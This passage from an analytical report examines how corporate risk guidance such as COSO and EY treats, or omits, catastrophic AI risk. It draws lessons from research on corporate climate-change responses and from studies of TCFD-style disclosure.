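COSO's 2026 guidance leaves out catastrophic AI risks such as human extinction. That would be reasonable in a guide that only covered tasks such as checking invoices, but COSO also addresses the guidance to board committees and risk managers, and by 2026 others had shown that general advice on AI risk could cover catastrophe. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting a voluntary AI risk framework for organisations of all kinds. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, told NIST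 that its draft gave too little weight to unlikely but catastrophic risks to society. It pointed out that an earlier NIST concept paper had a passage on them, and that another NIST publication already included "catastrophic adverse effects" in its impact scale. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote guidance on managing these risks to go with the NIST framework. Leaving the subject out was therefore a choice about scope, and risk managers could find advice on it elsewhere if they knew to look.

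### What executives say about AI risk

Advisers' guidance may not reflect what companies worry about. *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks* (Beasley, Branson and Pagach) reports the results of an autumn 2025 survey of 1,735 executives around the world by researchers at North Carolina State University and AICPA-CIMA, an accountants' association.

Respondents were asked how far their organisation viewed generative AI as a top risk. It was a top-ten risk for 23% and a top concern outside the top ten for another 23%. A further 30% had it in their risk register as a lesser risk, and the remaining 24% did not consider it important.

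The answers do not show what kind of AI risk the executives had in mind. The question was about risks to "your organization" and had a single box for all of them. An executive who feared an AI catastrophe would have given the same answer as one who feared a lawsuit over a chatbot.

Respondents also rated, on a five-point scale, how concerned they were that competitors were using generative AI more effectively. Overall, 30% chose one of the top two ratings. Among the 453 who said AI was already having a large effect on their business model, 54% did.

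The regional results suggest that "AI risk" in a register does not usually mean fear of falling behind. North American executives were the most likely to put AI in their top ten risks, at 27%, and the least likely to be very concerned about competitors, at 22%. Transport companies showed the same pattern among industries, with 34% and 21%, though there were only 48 of them. Many executives were evidently worried about something else, such as security or regulation.

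Beasley and colleagues nevertheless end by warning against delay. They write that leaders who act now can expect a lasting advantage, while those who wait may face growing risk from AI and from "better prepared competitors". They also suggest that companies in some fast-growing markets may fear that falling behind "could be existential", meaning fatal to the company.

The survey gives only weak support for this. It ran only once, so it could not track what happened to slow adopters, and it relied on executives' own opinions of their position. Of those who said AI was transforming their business model, 73% also said it was giving them a strategic advantage. That might be true, but executives who have spent heavily on AI have an obvious reason to believe it. The conclusion may still be right, since rivals with better technology do put companies out of business. But the advice about delay is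 the researchers' interpretation, and none of their questions would have prompted executives to mention a danger to society.

### From unforeseeable shocks to more AI

EY goes further in *How can AI build resilience*, a 2026 study for risk managers at large companies. It starts with unlikely disasters, which risk matrices handle badly. EY argues that risks now spread faster and set off one another, so companies should take such disasters more seriously, including ones "nobody has even imagined yet". It calls AI "indispensable" to risk management because AI can model thousands of possible disasters and watch for early signs of all of them, which people cannot do by hand. EY also says that companies that use AI will be ready for the next crisis before their competitors, and that waiting to see how the technology develops is no longer good enough.

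The first steps are sensible. AI could well help a risk team work through more scenarios. In an example from EY, a European car manufacturer built a system of about 15 AI agents that watch world events for effects on its business. Its chief risk officer told EY that the system, then still in trial, identified how closing the Strait of Hormuz could affect helium supplies, and therefore the company's factories, well before the media covered it.

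But neither one success in a trial nor EY's survey of 1,200 risk professionals shows that AI can make "failures of imagination a thing of the past", as EY hopes. In the survey, 70% of "Risk Strategists" expected AI to transform how their risk teams work, compared with 40% of "Risk Traditionalists". EY had sorted people into these groups partly by whether they saw risk management as a way to help the business grow, and people who think that way may simply be more enthusiastic about new tools. EY also concedes that being unprepared has not put companies at a competitive disadvantage so far, because almost all of them were unprepared.

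EY's discussion of AI as a source of danger opens with two shocks that risk managers were facing in 2026, the war in Iran and the sudden ability of frontier AI models to find software weaknesses on a massive scale. EY offers no advice on either. Later it treats AI's unpredictability as a problem for companies' investment plans, because a new model might make a project out of date before it is finished. EY recommends planning for "future-ready" adoption.

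The ability to find weaknesses in software everywhere threatens the public as well as companies, but EY reframes it as a question about how to buy AI without regretting it. This danger is much smaller than a catastrophe that kills millions, so the example shows only that such reframing can happen. EY recommends safeguards such as kill switches, but it also encourages companies to consider letting AI agents act with less detailed human supervision. It argues that people who have to approve every small decision stop paying attention. That is a fair point, but a company worried about losing control of AI would want evidence before acting on it.

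In May 2026, the business school IMD published a shorter version of the competitive argument, *Stop developing an obsolete AI strategy part 2*. In it, three consultants warn that "the next existential threat to your organization" could be a competitor that suddenly improves its AI, or a new company from another industry. They say companies that fail to prepare "will not get a second chance", and they recommend quarterly reviews of outside developments, a board committee on AI risk, and experiments with several AI business models at once.

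Businesspeople often call a threat to a company's survival "existential," and the consultants make clear that they mean the company's existence. The article shows no sign that they borrowed the word from debates about human extinction. Someone searching board papers for "existential" could still mistake such business threats for threats to humanity. A board committee of the kind IMD recommends could also discuss catastrophic AI risk, but the consultants list only business threats for it to watch for.

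Many of the people giving this advice make money helping companies follow it. One of the 2021 paper's authors was responsible for turning ideas into new Deloitte services, and the paper recommends Deloitte's trademarked framework for trustworthy AI. Deloitte summarised the later guidance in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* and offers to advise companies on applying it. EY presents a set of its own products, called Value Blueprints, as the solution to the difficulties of adoption. IMD's three authors are all partners in or founders of consulting businesses.

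Consultants have little to sell to a company that decides to wait, so readers should be wary of their warnings that waiting is dangerous, though the warnings may still be right. This incentive does not explain why consultants leave out catastrophe, because they also earn money by preparing clients for disasters and would presumably sell advice on this one if enough clients wanted it.

### A framework that counts harm to other people

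The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, researchers and civil society groups, was another of the "players" in COSO's 2021 table. It has taken a broader approach. In May 2026 it published a draft Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework for boards and senior managers, which it introduced in *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management*.

The announcement has some of the same selling points as the consultants' advice, such as the claim that companies that move early will be more competitive. But it means moving early on governance, and it lists both lost revenue and harm to "people and society" as things companies should try to prevent. It also calls on companies to look beyond their own operations to their suppliers and customers.

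Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a companion document published in July, separates risks to the company from its AI's impacts on people, society and the environment, much as the EU's two materiality tests do. Companies can rank risks by their effect on costs, operations or strategy, and impacts by how widespread, serious and hard to undo they are.

An AI catastrophe would get the worst possible rating on all three. The company might still rank it low because it seems unlikely, but not just because its shareholders have a limited amount to lose. Partnership on AI also suggests that companies explain which risks they can reduce themselves, which "require action by other entities", such as suppliers or governments, and what leverage they have over those entities. COSO's list of five responses does not include getting others to act.

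The recommendations on governance and strategy do not mention mass death or loss of control, though they include paying attention to unknown risks and to business relationships that affect global security. A company could follow them without ever considering a catastrophe. They are also voluntary drafts, and few companies currently cover security effects. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) found that 64% of its sample covered fairness or bias, while 6% covered effects on global or national security.

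### The case for leaving catastrophe to others

Most companies that use COSO's guidance are AI adopters, and as the scoring example showed, one adopter can do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If a supermarket lists catastrophic AI risk in its risk register and no action follows, the entry takes up time and may make the register look less serious.

Adopters also have more urgent work. In the Deloitte survey behind the 2021 paper, only about 34% of companies using AI kept a formal inventory of their AI systems, and about 26% had one executive in charge of AI risk. A hospital that does not know which of its departments rely on AI should find out before it considers whether AI could cause human extinction. COSO's advice would help it do that, which would make patients safer.

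Losing to competitors is a real danger too. If a company fails, its workers lose their jobs and its lenders may lose their money, whether or not AI ever causes a catastrophe. Directors are supposed to worry about this, so they are not necessarily avoiding a more important subject when they discuss a rival's use of AI.

The strongest support for this division of labour comes from people who take catastrophe seriously. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put developers and governments first, based on who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. An ordinary adopter's failure to act would seldom allow a catastrophe.

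Governments have a further advantage because a law binds careful and careless companies alike. Many people would also prefer that elected governments, rather than the boards of supermarkets and banks, decide how much danger from AI is acceptable.

Together, these arguments are a good defence of the guidance as advice for adopters, but a much weaker defence of it as advice for developers, who need to count harm to the public somewhere in their own risk process. The 2021 paper is for companies that develop AI models as well as those that use them, but it has no separate procedure for a company whose model could cause a catastrophe. A frontier developer that relied on it would get the same five responses as the supermarket, and the same list of consequences for its reputation, share price and legal bills.

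Adopters could also take a few small steps without claiming to control the danger. The 2026 guidance already tells them to track how suppliers update their models. They could also ask what a supplier tests for before releasing a model, and what would make the supplier delay the release. A supplier could ignore one customer, but it might answer if many large ones asked. Adopters can also pay for research. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, and reviewed its design without influencing the analysis or the results.

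## How five Australian companies made climate change ordinary business

Companies have been responding to climate change for much longer than to the risk of an AI catastrophe, and many began by publicly accepting that climate change was a serious danger. COSO's guidance doesn't describe an AI catastrophe as a serious danger, so climate change is a better guide to what companies do after they accept a warning.

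Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg, management researchers at Australian universities, followed five large corporations operating in Australia from 2005 to 2015. They published the study in 2017 as *An Inconvenient Truth* and summarised it in *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (2018). The companies worked in banking, manufacturing, insurance, media and energy, and all five were leaders in promoting their work on climate change. Wright and Nyberg compared the companies' histories and found the same three stages in each, which they called framing, localizing and normalizing.

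### From climate leadership to "core stuff"

In the framing stage, senior executives presented climate change as a strategic issue that their companies could help to solve. They talked about innovation, opportunity and leadership, and avoided mentioning doom, regulation or sacrifice. The global sustainability manager of one of the five companies, which was among the world's largest industrial conglomerates, said, "We're eliminating the false choice between great economics and the environment". The executives did not deny the danger, but they had already ruled out giving up anything profitable to reduce it.

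In the localizing stage, managers turned these statements into everyday practices, such as saving energy and selling "green" products. To prove that the work was good for business, they developed internal measures of money saved on energy, staff satisfaction and sales of the new products. In The Conversation's *Corporate climate risk is all about turning a profit*, Wright and Nyberg give an example from their wider research. A manager at a financial services company told them that the easiest response to climate change was to trade carbon permits, because "There's a way to make money!"

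In the normalizing stage, the companies scaled back their climate work. Some had new chief executives who promised a return to basics, and some saw new opportunities in fossil fuels. Others merged climate change into vaguer programmes on "sustainability" or "resilience". A senior manager at a large insurer described the earlier work as "a nice thing to have in good times" and said that in hard times the company got back to "core stuff".

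Wright and Nyberg argue that criticism drove this process. After the framing stage, some critics doubted that the companies were sincere, while others complained that the climate work did not make enough money. Managers responded to both with the practices and measures of the localizing stage. These attracted more criticism from shareholders, politicians, the media and other managers, and executives eventually settled the argument by putting shareholder value first. The measures may have made that decision easier, because a company that justifies its climate work by lower energy bills and better staff morale has a reason to stop when those benefits shrink, even if the climate is getting worse.

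### Four risks that a company can manage

*Performative and political* (Nyberg and Wright, 2016), an earlier article based on interviews and documents, describes how companies fit climate change into their risk management. Managers first describe climate change as a risk repeatedly, until that seems the natural way to think about it. They then give the risk a monetary value, build it into ordinary market practices, and defend this approach through political activity such as lobbying.

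The companies divided climate change into physical, regulatory, market and reputational risks. A storm might damage a factory, a government might tax carbon, a rival might sell electric cars, or customers might object to palm oil. A company can assign each problem to staff who already handle similar ones. One sustainability manager told the researchers, "My job is to keep their risk as low as possible". All four categories describe ways climate change could hurt the company, so its own emissions matter only if somebody else makes them expensive or embarrassing.

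The scheme also misses some risks. Insurers set prices using past weather, and a manager told Wright and Nyberg that hail in Perth had been "completely unknown" to the industry until it happened. Insurers called it an "unmodelled risk" because nobody had a detailed model for pricing it. Energy companies that promoted coal-seam gas as a cleaner fuel were also unprepared for the farmers and local communities who fought fracking. Nyberg and Wright argue that such mistakes harm less powerful people more, but can also create openings for better responses.

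*Fueling climate (in)action* (Ferns and Amaeshi, 2021) describes a similar pattern at the oil company BP, based on 63 speeches, letters and other texts by its chief executives and 283 newspaper articles. From about 2000 to 2007, the chief executives discussed climate change mainly in terms of technology and progress. They then put more emphasis on returns to shareholders, and from about 2008 they increasingly called on governments to set a price for carbon. Ferns and Amaeshi conclude that BP adopted its critics' language and formed partnerships with environmental groups while protecting its main business. This suggests that the pattern is not limited to Australia, although an oil company is an extreme case because its product is the source of the problem.

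### Reasons for caution about the five companies

Five companies in one country are enough to show that this kind of decline happens, but not how common it is. Wright and Nyberg studied companies that had publicly presented themselves as leaders, so all five started with a level of enthusiasm that could easily fall, whereas a company that promised little in 2005 might have done more by 2015.

During the study, Australia's government also rolled back climate laws that had given companies a financial reason to cut emissions. Wright and Nyberg count this among the causes of normalizing, but a sceptic could argue that it was the main cause and that the companies' own framing made little difference.

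Wright and Nyberg also openly criticize corporate self-regulation. They want governments to regulate the extraction and use of fossil fuels, and they describe relying too much on corporations as "folly". According to LSE's *Book Review* (2016), a core message of their book on the subject is that companies tell myths about climate change to protect destructive activities. Their views don't make the three stages wrong, but a researcher with more sympathy for business might have described some of the same cuts as sensible budgeting.

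### Companies where the change lasted

*Corporate Action on Climate Change* (Metzner, 2022) examines 19 listed European companies that make steel, chemicals or electricity. They had also recast climate change as a manageable "climate risk", which Metzner calls "linguistic cleansing". Yet five of the 19 were aligning their core business with cutting emissions.

One of the five, a utility, was selling all its coal and gas power plants. It planned to cut emissions from its own operations by 75% between 2019 and 2030, and to eliminate them by 2040. The company said that including a carbon price in its scenario analyses had influenced the decision to sell. It also lobbied for an extra carbon tax of €35 a tonne, because the tax would increase demand for its low-carbon services. An employee told Metzner that the company's opportunities from climate change were greater than its risks, the kind of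 reframing that Wright and Nyberg distrust.

The sale may have improved the utility's own emissions figures more than it helped the climate, since a buyer could keep running the plants. Still, unlike the five Australian companies, the utility changed its business, most likely for financial reasons. The price of an EU emission permit rose from €8 in early 2018 to €90 in December 2021, and renewable power had become cheap. European steelmakers faced the same climate policies, though with some free permits, but they had no affordable clean technology and could not easily pass higher costs on to customers. One steelmaker's head of sustainability said, "We need to be seen to be taking it seriously". Reframing a danger as a business risk seems to work best when a company has to pay for contributing to the danger and has a profitable way to avoid paying.

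Values can also make a difference. *Toward a Process Theory of Making Sustainability Strategies Legitimate in Action* (Hengst, Jarzabkowski and colleagues, 2020) is a three-year study of TechPro, a manufacturer of premium consumer goods with about 20,000 employees. One researcher observed the company for 80 days and carried out 90 interviews. After TechPro introduced a formal sustainability strategy in 2012, a team that managed energy and water at one factory had to collect more detailed data and at first saw little point in it. A year later, the team was using monthly figures to spot leaks and waste that annual figures would have revealed too late.

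In Wright and Nyberg's terms this was localizing, but at TechPro it led to more ambitious plans. By 2015 the company was planning to replace a factory that was efficient and not obsolete with a greener one, and had accepted that the investment would take longer to pay off. A manager said that experience with smaller projects had made such investments possible.

TechPro's top management also agreed to hold back a design that used less water without raising costs, because its engineers had found in tests that it could encourage germs to grow. No rule required the engineers to report this, and they believed that competitors' products must have the same problem. Releasing the design would have put TechPro ahead of its rivals. Of all these companies' decisions, this was the closest to the choice facing an AI developer whose model fails a safety test while its competitors go ahead.

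TechPro was family-owned, financially comfortable and committed to environmental goals long before 2012. Hengst and colleagues expect their findings to apply mainly where staff already believe in the new strategy. Their study also covered three years, far fewer than Wright and Nyberg's ten, so TechPro could have started cutting back later.

Results can vary even within one company. *Organizational structure from interaction* (Soderstrom and Weber, 2019) draws on 18 months at a large biomedical company, where some sustainability efforts became part of formal procedures and others faded. According to Kellogg Insight's *Sustainability is a team effort*, the company adopted a green purchasing policy and created a job to support it, although customers had not asked for this and some suppliers resisted. Its work on greener products stalled despite upcoming regulation. Soderstrom and Weber attribute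 the difference to how well employees' conversations about each issue went, which an outsider could not learn from an annual report.

### Signs of reframing in AI documents

Each of Wright and Nyberg's stages suggests something to look for in what a company writes about AI.

| Stage | Sign of reframing | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The company mentions a danger to the public, then discusses only its own growth, reputation or legal costs | It also says what it would give up to reduce the danger |
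| Localizing | Every measure of its safety work counts a benefit to the company | At least one measure tracks danger to outsiders and can delay or stop a product |
| Normalizing | Over several years, a specific danger dissolves into phrases like "responsible AI", or loses its budget or owner | The danger keeps its budget and owner through a bad year |

The framing sign is weak evidence on its own, because the European utility would have shown it too. The normalizing sign is stronger evidence, but a reader needs documents from at least two different years to find it.

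COSO's 2021 guidance shows a mild form of the framing sign, moving straight from "societal stresses" to costs for the company. But unlike the Australian companies, which began by accepting that climate change was a danger, COSO had no warning of catastrophe to reframe.

The localizing sign fits better. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) calls the rapid spread of generative AI "welcome", and its measures track how reliably a company does its own work, though a guide to internal control would probably include few other measures.

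The introduction to the 2026 guidance doesn't list the "societal stresses" mentioned in 2021 among its risks. The newer guidance has a narrower subject, so the omission isn't necessarily a retreat. COSO also has no AI models to release and no safety team to cut when profits fall. It makes more sense to look for signs of normalizing in the annual reports and share prospectuses of companies that have both.

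### Where AI differs from climate change

Human-caused climate change is an accepted scientific finding, and a company can measure its contribution in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Outsiders can therefore compare a company's promises with its emissions. A tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, so governments can charge for each tonne.

Experts still dispute the probability of an AI catastrophe, and nobody has a unit for measuring how much a company adds to it. Test results, safety budgets and delayed releases are useful evidence, but their connection to that probability is indirect and uncertain. Governments can still fine developers or require safety tests, but they cannot charge a developer for each unit of catastrophic risk the way the EU charged the utility for its carbon.

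Normalizing is harder to recognise in AI companies than in the Australian ones. The science gave the Australian companies no reason to cut back their climate work, so the cuts are fairly good evidence that the companies gave in to business pressure. An AI company that stops writing about catastrophe might have done the same, or it might have seen new evidence that the danger was smaller than it had feared. A reader would need to see that evidence to tell which.

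A company that loses interest in climate change will still face storms, floods and hail in places where its insurers did not expect them. These events are reminders of the risk, and the company's critics can point to them. AI may cause smaller accidents that serve as similar reminders, but nobody can count on them happening before a catastrophe, or on companies recognising them as warnings.

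## Voluntary climate reporting under the TCFD

The five Australian companies each described climate change in their own way. From 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) offered companies a common format, and more than 4,900 organisations eventually endorsed it. Because so many companies were answering the same questions, researchers could measure whether a voluntary framework made reports more informative or only longer.

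### What the TCFD asked for

The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, set up the task force in 2015 under the businessman Michael Bloomberg. In June 2017 the TCFD published its recommendations, under four headings:

- Governance: how the board and senior managers oversee climate risks.
- Strategy: which climate risks and opportunities the company faces, and what they could do to its business and finances.
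- Risk management: how the company identifies, assesses and manages those risks.
- Metrics and targets: the figures the company uses, including its greenhouse gas emissions, and the targets it has set.

The strategy heading includes scenario analysis, in which a company describes how its plans would hold up in different futures, including one where warming stays at or below 2°C. An oil company might work out which of its fields would still make money if demand fell sharply. It can do this without estimating how likely that future is, the step that makes an AI catastrophe so hard to score in a risk register.

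The TCFD wrote for investors, lenders and insurers. It asked what climate change could do to a company, whereas other sustainability frameworks often emphasise what a company does to the climate, as Hejrani explains in *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework*. This fits the job of the Financial Stability Board, which worried that investors who couldn't tell which companies were exposed would misprice them and then sell in a panic. The financial framing also drew in companies that emit very little, since even a hotel chain that runs entirely on solar power can lose its beach hotels to storms.

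The TCFD asked companies for financially material information, including their own emissions, since a heavy emitter has more to lose from a carbon tax. It also asked about opportunities, such as new markets for electric cars, and a company could use that part to write about its products instead of the danger from climate change.

In 2023 the Financial Stability Board declared the TCFD's work complete and passed its responsibilities to the International Sustainability Standards Board, which had based its climate standard, IFRS S2, on the TCFD's recommendations. By then, some governments had made similar reporting compulsory.

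The TCFD's 2023 status report found that 58% of companies made at least five of the 11 detailed disclosures under the four headings for 2022, up from 18% in 2020 (summarised in *Disclosure Dynamism*, González Cortés, Lodh and colleagues, 2025). But one vague sentence about the board can add as much to a count like this as a full account of what the board decided.

### Did supporters report more?

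For *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler et al. (2022) trained a language model called ClimateBERT to measure how much companies wrote under each heading, because doing this by hand would have taken years. Three of the team, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold, described the work on the blog of the PRI, a network of investors. They trained the model to sort climate text into the four TCFD categories, using more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk and more than 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports.

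They then ran the model on six years of annual reports from more than 800 TCFD supporters, including reports from before 2017. By 2020, the amount of climate information had risen by only about 1.9 percentage points, mostly in governance and risk management. Except in energy and utilities, supporters wrote little about strategy or about metrics and targets, the categories that would show an investor how exposed a company is. The researchers concluded that supporters had mostly rearranged information they already published, and had cherry-picked the categories that revealed the least.

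"Cherry-picking" here refers to the mix of subjects the reports cover, and some of it may have a more innocent explanation. According to Hejrani, the TCFD told companies to always treat governance and risk management as material. A company that honestly thought climate change would barely affect its business might have covered those two subjects and said little about the others.

The study also had no comparison group of companies that did not support the TCFD, so the 1.9-point change could have been a small response to the framework or part of a general trend towards longer annual reports.

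Hejrani compared TCFD supporters with other companies, using about 45,800 yearly observations of US companies from 2011 to 2022. Before 2017, climate text grew at about the same rate in both groups. After 2017 it grew faster among supporters, and the extra growth equalled about 9% of the average company's climate text. When Hejrani tested false start dates of 2014, 2015 and 2016 for the TCFD, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that something changed around 2017.

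Hejrani's results by category only partly support the charge of cherry-picking. Supporters' extra text on governance equaled about 72% of the sample average, compared with 17% for risk management and 12% for strategy. But companies wrote so little about governance that nearly all of the extra words were about strategy. Supporters showed no clear increase for metrics and targets, which Hejrani thinks is because many US companies already had to report their emissions to the government.

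The studies' different samples and methods could explain their different conclusions. Bingler and colleagues followed supporters around the world up to 2020, while Hejrani studied only US companies and had two more years of data. Bingler and colleagues also judged the increase by its size, but a small increase can still be a real effect if similar companies show none. Hejrani compared supporters with companies that had not endorsed the framework, whose climate text did not increase after 2017.

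Hejrani tested whether the additional climate text gave investors new information by checking whether share prices moved in the three days around each filing. In 2018, prices rose more for TCFD supporters whose climate text had grown unexpectedly. They did not in 2019 or 2020, so this is weak evidence that investors learned much.

González Cortés and colleagues found a larger increase in Britain. They analysed 780 annual reports from companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market. Among the middle fifth of companies, the share of sentences making environmental claims rose from 0.85% in 2016 to 2.86% in 2023. Among manufacturers it rose from 0.93% to 5.17%. These shares rose by only two to four percentage points, but they became three to five times as large. A rise of 1.9 points could likewise be large if companies started from a low level.

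The British figures can't show what caused the increase. Every large British company knew that compulsory reporting was coming, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. González Cortés and colleagues also counted any sentence that suggested a product or service was good for the environment, or less harmful than its competitors, so exaggerated claims would have raised the figure as much as honest ones.

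### The Cheap Talk Index

Bingler's team next looked at how precise companies' promises were. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, introduced a Cheap Talk Index, which is the share of a company's climate commitments that are vague:

Cheap Talk Index = vague commitments ÷ all commitments

ClimateBERT finds the passages in which a company commits to climate action and classifies each as specific or vague. To invent two examples, "we will cut emissions from our factories by 40% between 2019 and 2030" is specific, and "we are committed to a greener future" is vague. A company with 20 commitments, 12 of them vague, would score 0.6.

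The index measures only precision. A promise to cut emissions by 1% over 30 years is specific, and so is an ambitious target that the company will never meet. A company can improve its score just by deleting its vaguest sentences. Vague language is often boilerplate, but the index doesn't measure boilerplate directly, because it doesn't compare one company's wording with another's.

The team applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World Index, which covers large companies in developed countries. In an article about the study, Bingler and colleagues report that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the decade, while the ratio of vague to specific commitments rose by almost 80%. Among financial companies, commitments grew by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

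Bingler and colleagues then compared companies that took part in three climate initiatives with companies that did not. Any company could endorse the TCFD's recommendations. The Science Based Targets initiative checks companies' emissions targets against climate science. Climate Action 100+ is a coalition of investors that chooses large emitters and presses them to do more. The table shows the differences they found after allowing for country, sector, year and the companies' finances. A difference of one point means one more vague commitment in every hundred.

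| Initiative | What the company does | Difference in vagueness, 2010–2020 | Difference in vagueness, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCFD | Endorses the recommendations | 3.9 points vaguer | 2.5 points vaguer (weak evidence) |
| Science Based Targets initiative | Submits a target for checking | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Climate Action 100+ | Answers to investors who chose it | 3.6 points less vague | 4.1 points less vague |

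These differences are small compared with the rise in vagueness over the decade. The result for the Science Based Targets initiative is surprising, because a checked target should be specific. One possible reason is that a company may have one checked target and many other promises that haven't been checked.

### Why TCFD supporters were vaguer

TCFD supporters could have been vaguer for two reasons. Vague companies may have been more likely to join, since endorsing the recommendations was an easy way to look responsible. Or joining may have made companies vaguer, because they now had 11 disclosures to write and too few concrete plans to put in them.

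Bingler and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations. Suppose one bank had always made vague promises and endorsed the TCFD in 2017, while another had always made precise promises and never endorsed it. Supporters would look vaguer than non-supporters, although neither bank had changed. Researchers would need to compare how companies' promises changed after they endorsed the TCFD with how promises changed at similar companies that didn't endorse it.

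In an article for investors, the team wrote that supporting the TCFD "led to an increase in cheap talk", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. In their published paper, they say only that voluntary disclosure is associated with more cheap talk.

Hejrani did follow companies before and after 2017, but measured the amount of text rather than its vagueness. Even that design can't rule out selection entirely, because a new chief executive who cared about climate change might have both endorsed the TCFD and expanded the company's climate reporting, and would have expanded it even without the TCFD.

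The cause of vague reporting among TCFD members matters to anyone designing a reporting framework for AI. If companies that report vaguely are more eager to join, then requiring every company to report would at least stop them from using membership as an easy way to look good. But if the framework encourages vague writing, making it compulsory could spread vague reporting to more companies.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting helps. In their first study, Bingler and colleagues found that French companies disclosed much more than others, especially on strategy and on metrics and targets. France had required detailed climate reporting from large financial institutions since 2016. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025) found that the quantity and quality of reporting rose after New Zealand made TCFD-style disclosures compulsory. The framework's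 headings therefore don't seem to prevent good reporting, though laws also change who checks the reports and what happens to companies that write bad ones.

### Pressure from investors

Climate Action 100+ was the only one of the three initiatives whose companies made clearly more specific promises. It started in 2017 with 225 investors, and by 2023 it had more than 700, who together managed about $68 trillion. A small group of investors is responsible for talking to each target company. They meet its managers in private, and if the meetings fail, they can vote against management or support shareholder proposals. One of the coalition's original demands was that companies report in line with the TCFD's recommendations.

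Engagement of this kind lets investors ask a company follow-up questions about its reports. A company that promises "a greener future" may have to tell its largest shareholders what that means and when it will happen. This plausibly explains why the companies the coalition targets write more precisely than others, but they might have done so anyway.

The way the coalition chose its targets gave Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, a good way to test this. The first 100 companies were the largest emitters in one database, so companies could not volunteer or opt out, and investors could not favour those that were about to improve. The choice was also partly random because the database was unreliable. Only 46 of the coalition's targets were among the top 100 emitters in a rival database. Six months later, the coalition added 61 more companies, which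 investors picked by hand using unpublished criteria.

Hastreiter compared both groups with other large emitters in the same sectors, before and after the coalition started. The targeted companies did not increase the share of their annual reports about climate change more than the others did. Their emissions per unit of output, such as a tonne of steel, did not fall faster either.

They did set more ambitious emissions targets for 2035 and 2050, but mostly in the group that investors had hand-picked. Among the first 100, there was no clear effect on 2035 targets and only weak evidence of an effect on 2050 targets. Neither group set more ambitious targets for 2025, the only ones the managers then in charge were likely to have to meet. Hastreiter warns that setting distant targets without near ones could be a form of greenwashing.

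Investors may have picked companies that were planning to set ambitious targets anyway. Some investors told Hastreiter that choosing receptive companies was part of the "art of engagement". That is a sensible use of their time, but it makes their influence look greater than it is.

These results are consistent with the Cheap Talk Index, because Hastreiter measured how much companies wrote about climate change, and a company can become more precise without writing more. But Bingler and colleagues combined the two groups of companies, so hand-picking could also explain some of the precision they found. Engagement is the most promising feature of voluntary climate reporting, but there is not yet good evidence that it caused the improvement.

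Investors might also have reason to care about AI risks that a developer's managers would leave out. A developer can lose no more than its equity, but a pension fund that owned shares in thousands of companies would lose money on all of them in a catastrophe. Climate Action 100+ uses a similar argument when it describes climate change as a danger to the whole financial system. A pension fund could ask an AI developer which test results would delay a release and who would decide. It would still count its own losses rather than other people's lives, but those losses would reflect far more of the damage than the developer's would.

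Size alone probably won't give investors this influence. Between 2017 and 2023, the coalition members' combined stake in the companies they targeted rose from an average of 4% to 19.5%, partly because some huge asset managers joined. Yet Hastreiter found little evidence that companies did more when the coalition owned more of them.

### Checking promises against emissions

Greenwashing means making a company's environmental conduct look better than it is, so researchers can detect it only by comparing what a company writes with what it does. A vague report might come from a company that is cutting its emissions quickly but describes the cuts poorly.

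Bingler and colleagues therefore compared the Cheap Talk Index with changes in emissions. They found no clear link from 2010 to 2020, but from 2017 to 2020, companies with vaguer promises increased their total emissions faster. The link was weaker and less consistent for emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they bought than for totals that included suppliers and customers, which are often estimates. This is some evidence of greenwashing in the later years, but it depends on the least reliable emissions figures.

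The team also found that companies with more bad environmental press made vaguer promises, and that companies with vaguer promises had more bad press the following year. A company might respond to a scandal with comforting generalities, or journalists might look harder at companies that make grand promises. Careless management could also cause both the scandals and the vague reports.

Other researchers found that climate talk can be followed by emissions cuts. In *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (2022, revised 2026), Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues studied calls between managers and investors at 4,921 companies from 2002 to 2024. Companies whose managers talked about climate change more than the companies' characteristics would predict went on to cut their emissions, though the cuts took longer to appear in industries such as energy. The link was strongest for unscripted answers to questions.

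Managers on these calls have to answer whatever investors ask, with less help from lawyers and communications staff than they get with an annual report. That may be why their answers predicted emissions cuts while vague commitments in annual reports did not, and it is another point in favour of engagement. As with the TCFD, though, the answers may not have caused the cuts. In *Firm Commitments*, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) also found that companies that made climate commitments went on to reduce their emissions further, but the companies most willing to commit may have been those that already planned to do so.

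More recently, *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) used ClimateBERT to compare several features of companies' climate reports with their emissions. It examined one recent report, usually a sustainability report, from each of 828 US-listed companies. It classed 86.5% of the reports as making explicit climate commitments and 77.6% as specific. Heavier emitters were more likely to make commitments. About 82% of companies in the lowest band of direct emissions did so, compared with more than 90% in most of the higher bands.

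This result is less encouraging than it first looks beside the rise in cheap talk. Hassani and colleagues counted a report as specific if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs were specific, so a company could pass with most of them still vague. They also chose the paragraphs by searching for terms such as "scope 1" and "carbon footprint", which are more likely to appear in technical passages than in vague promises.

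The study used only one report per company, so it could not show whether companies that made promises later cut their emissions. Heavy emitters might promise more because they have more to cut, because regulators and the public watch them more closely, or because they want to distract attention from their emissions.

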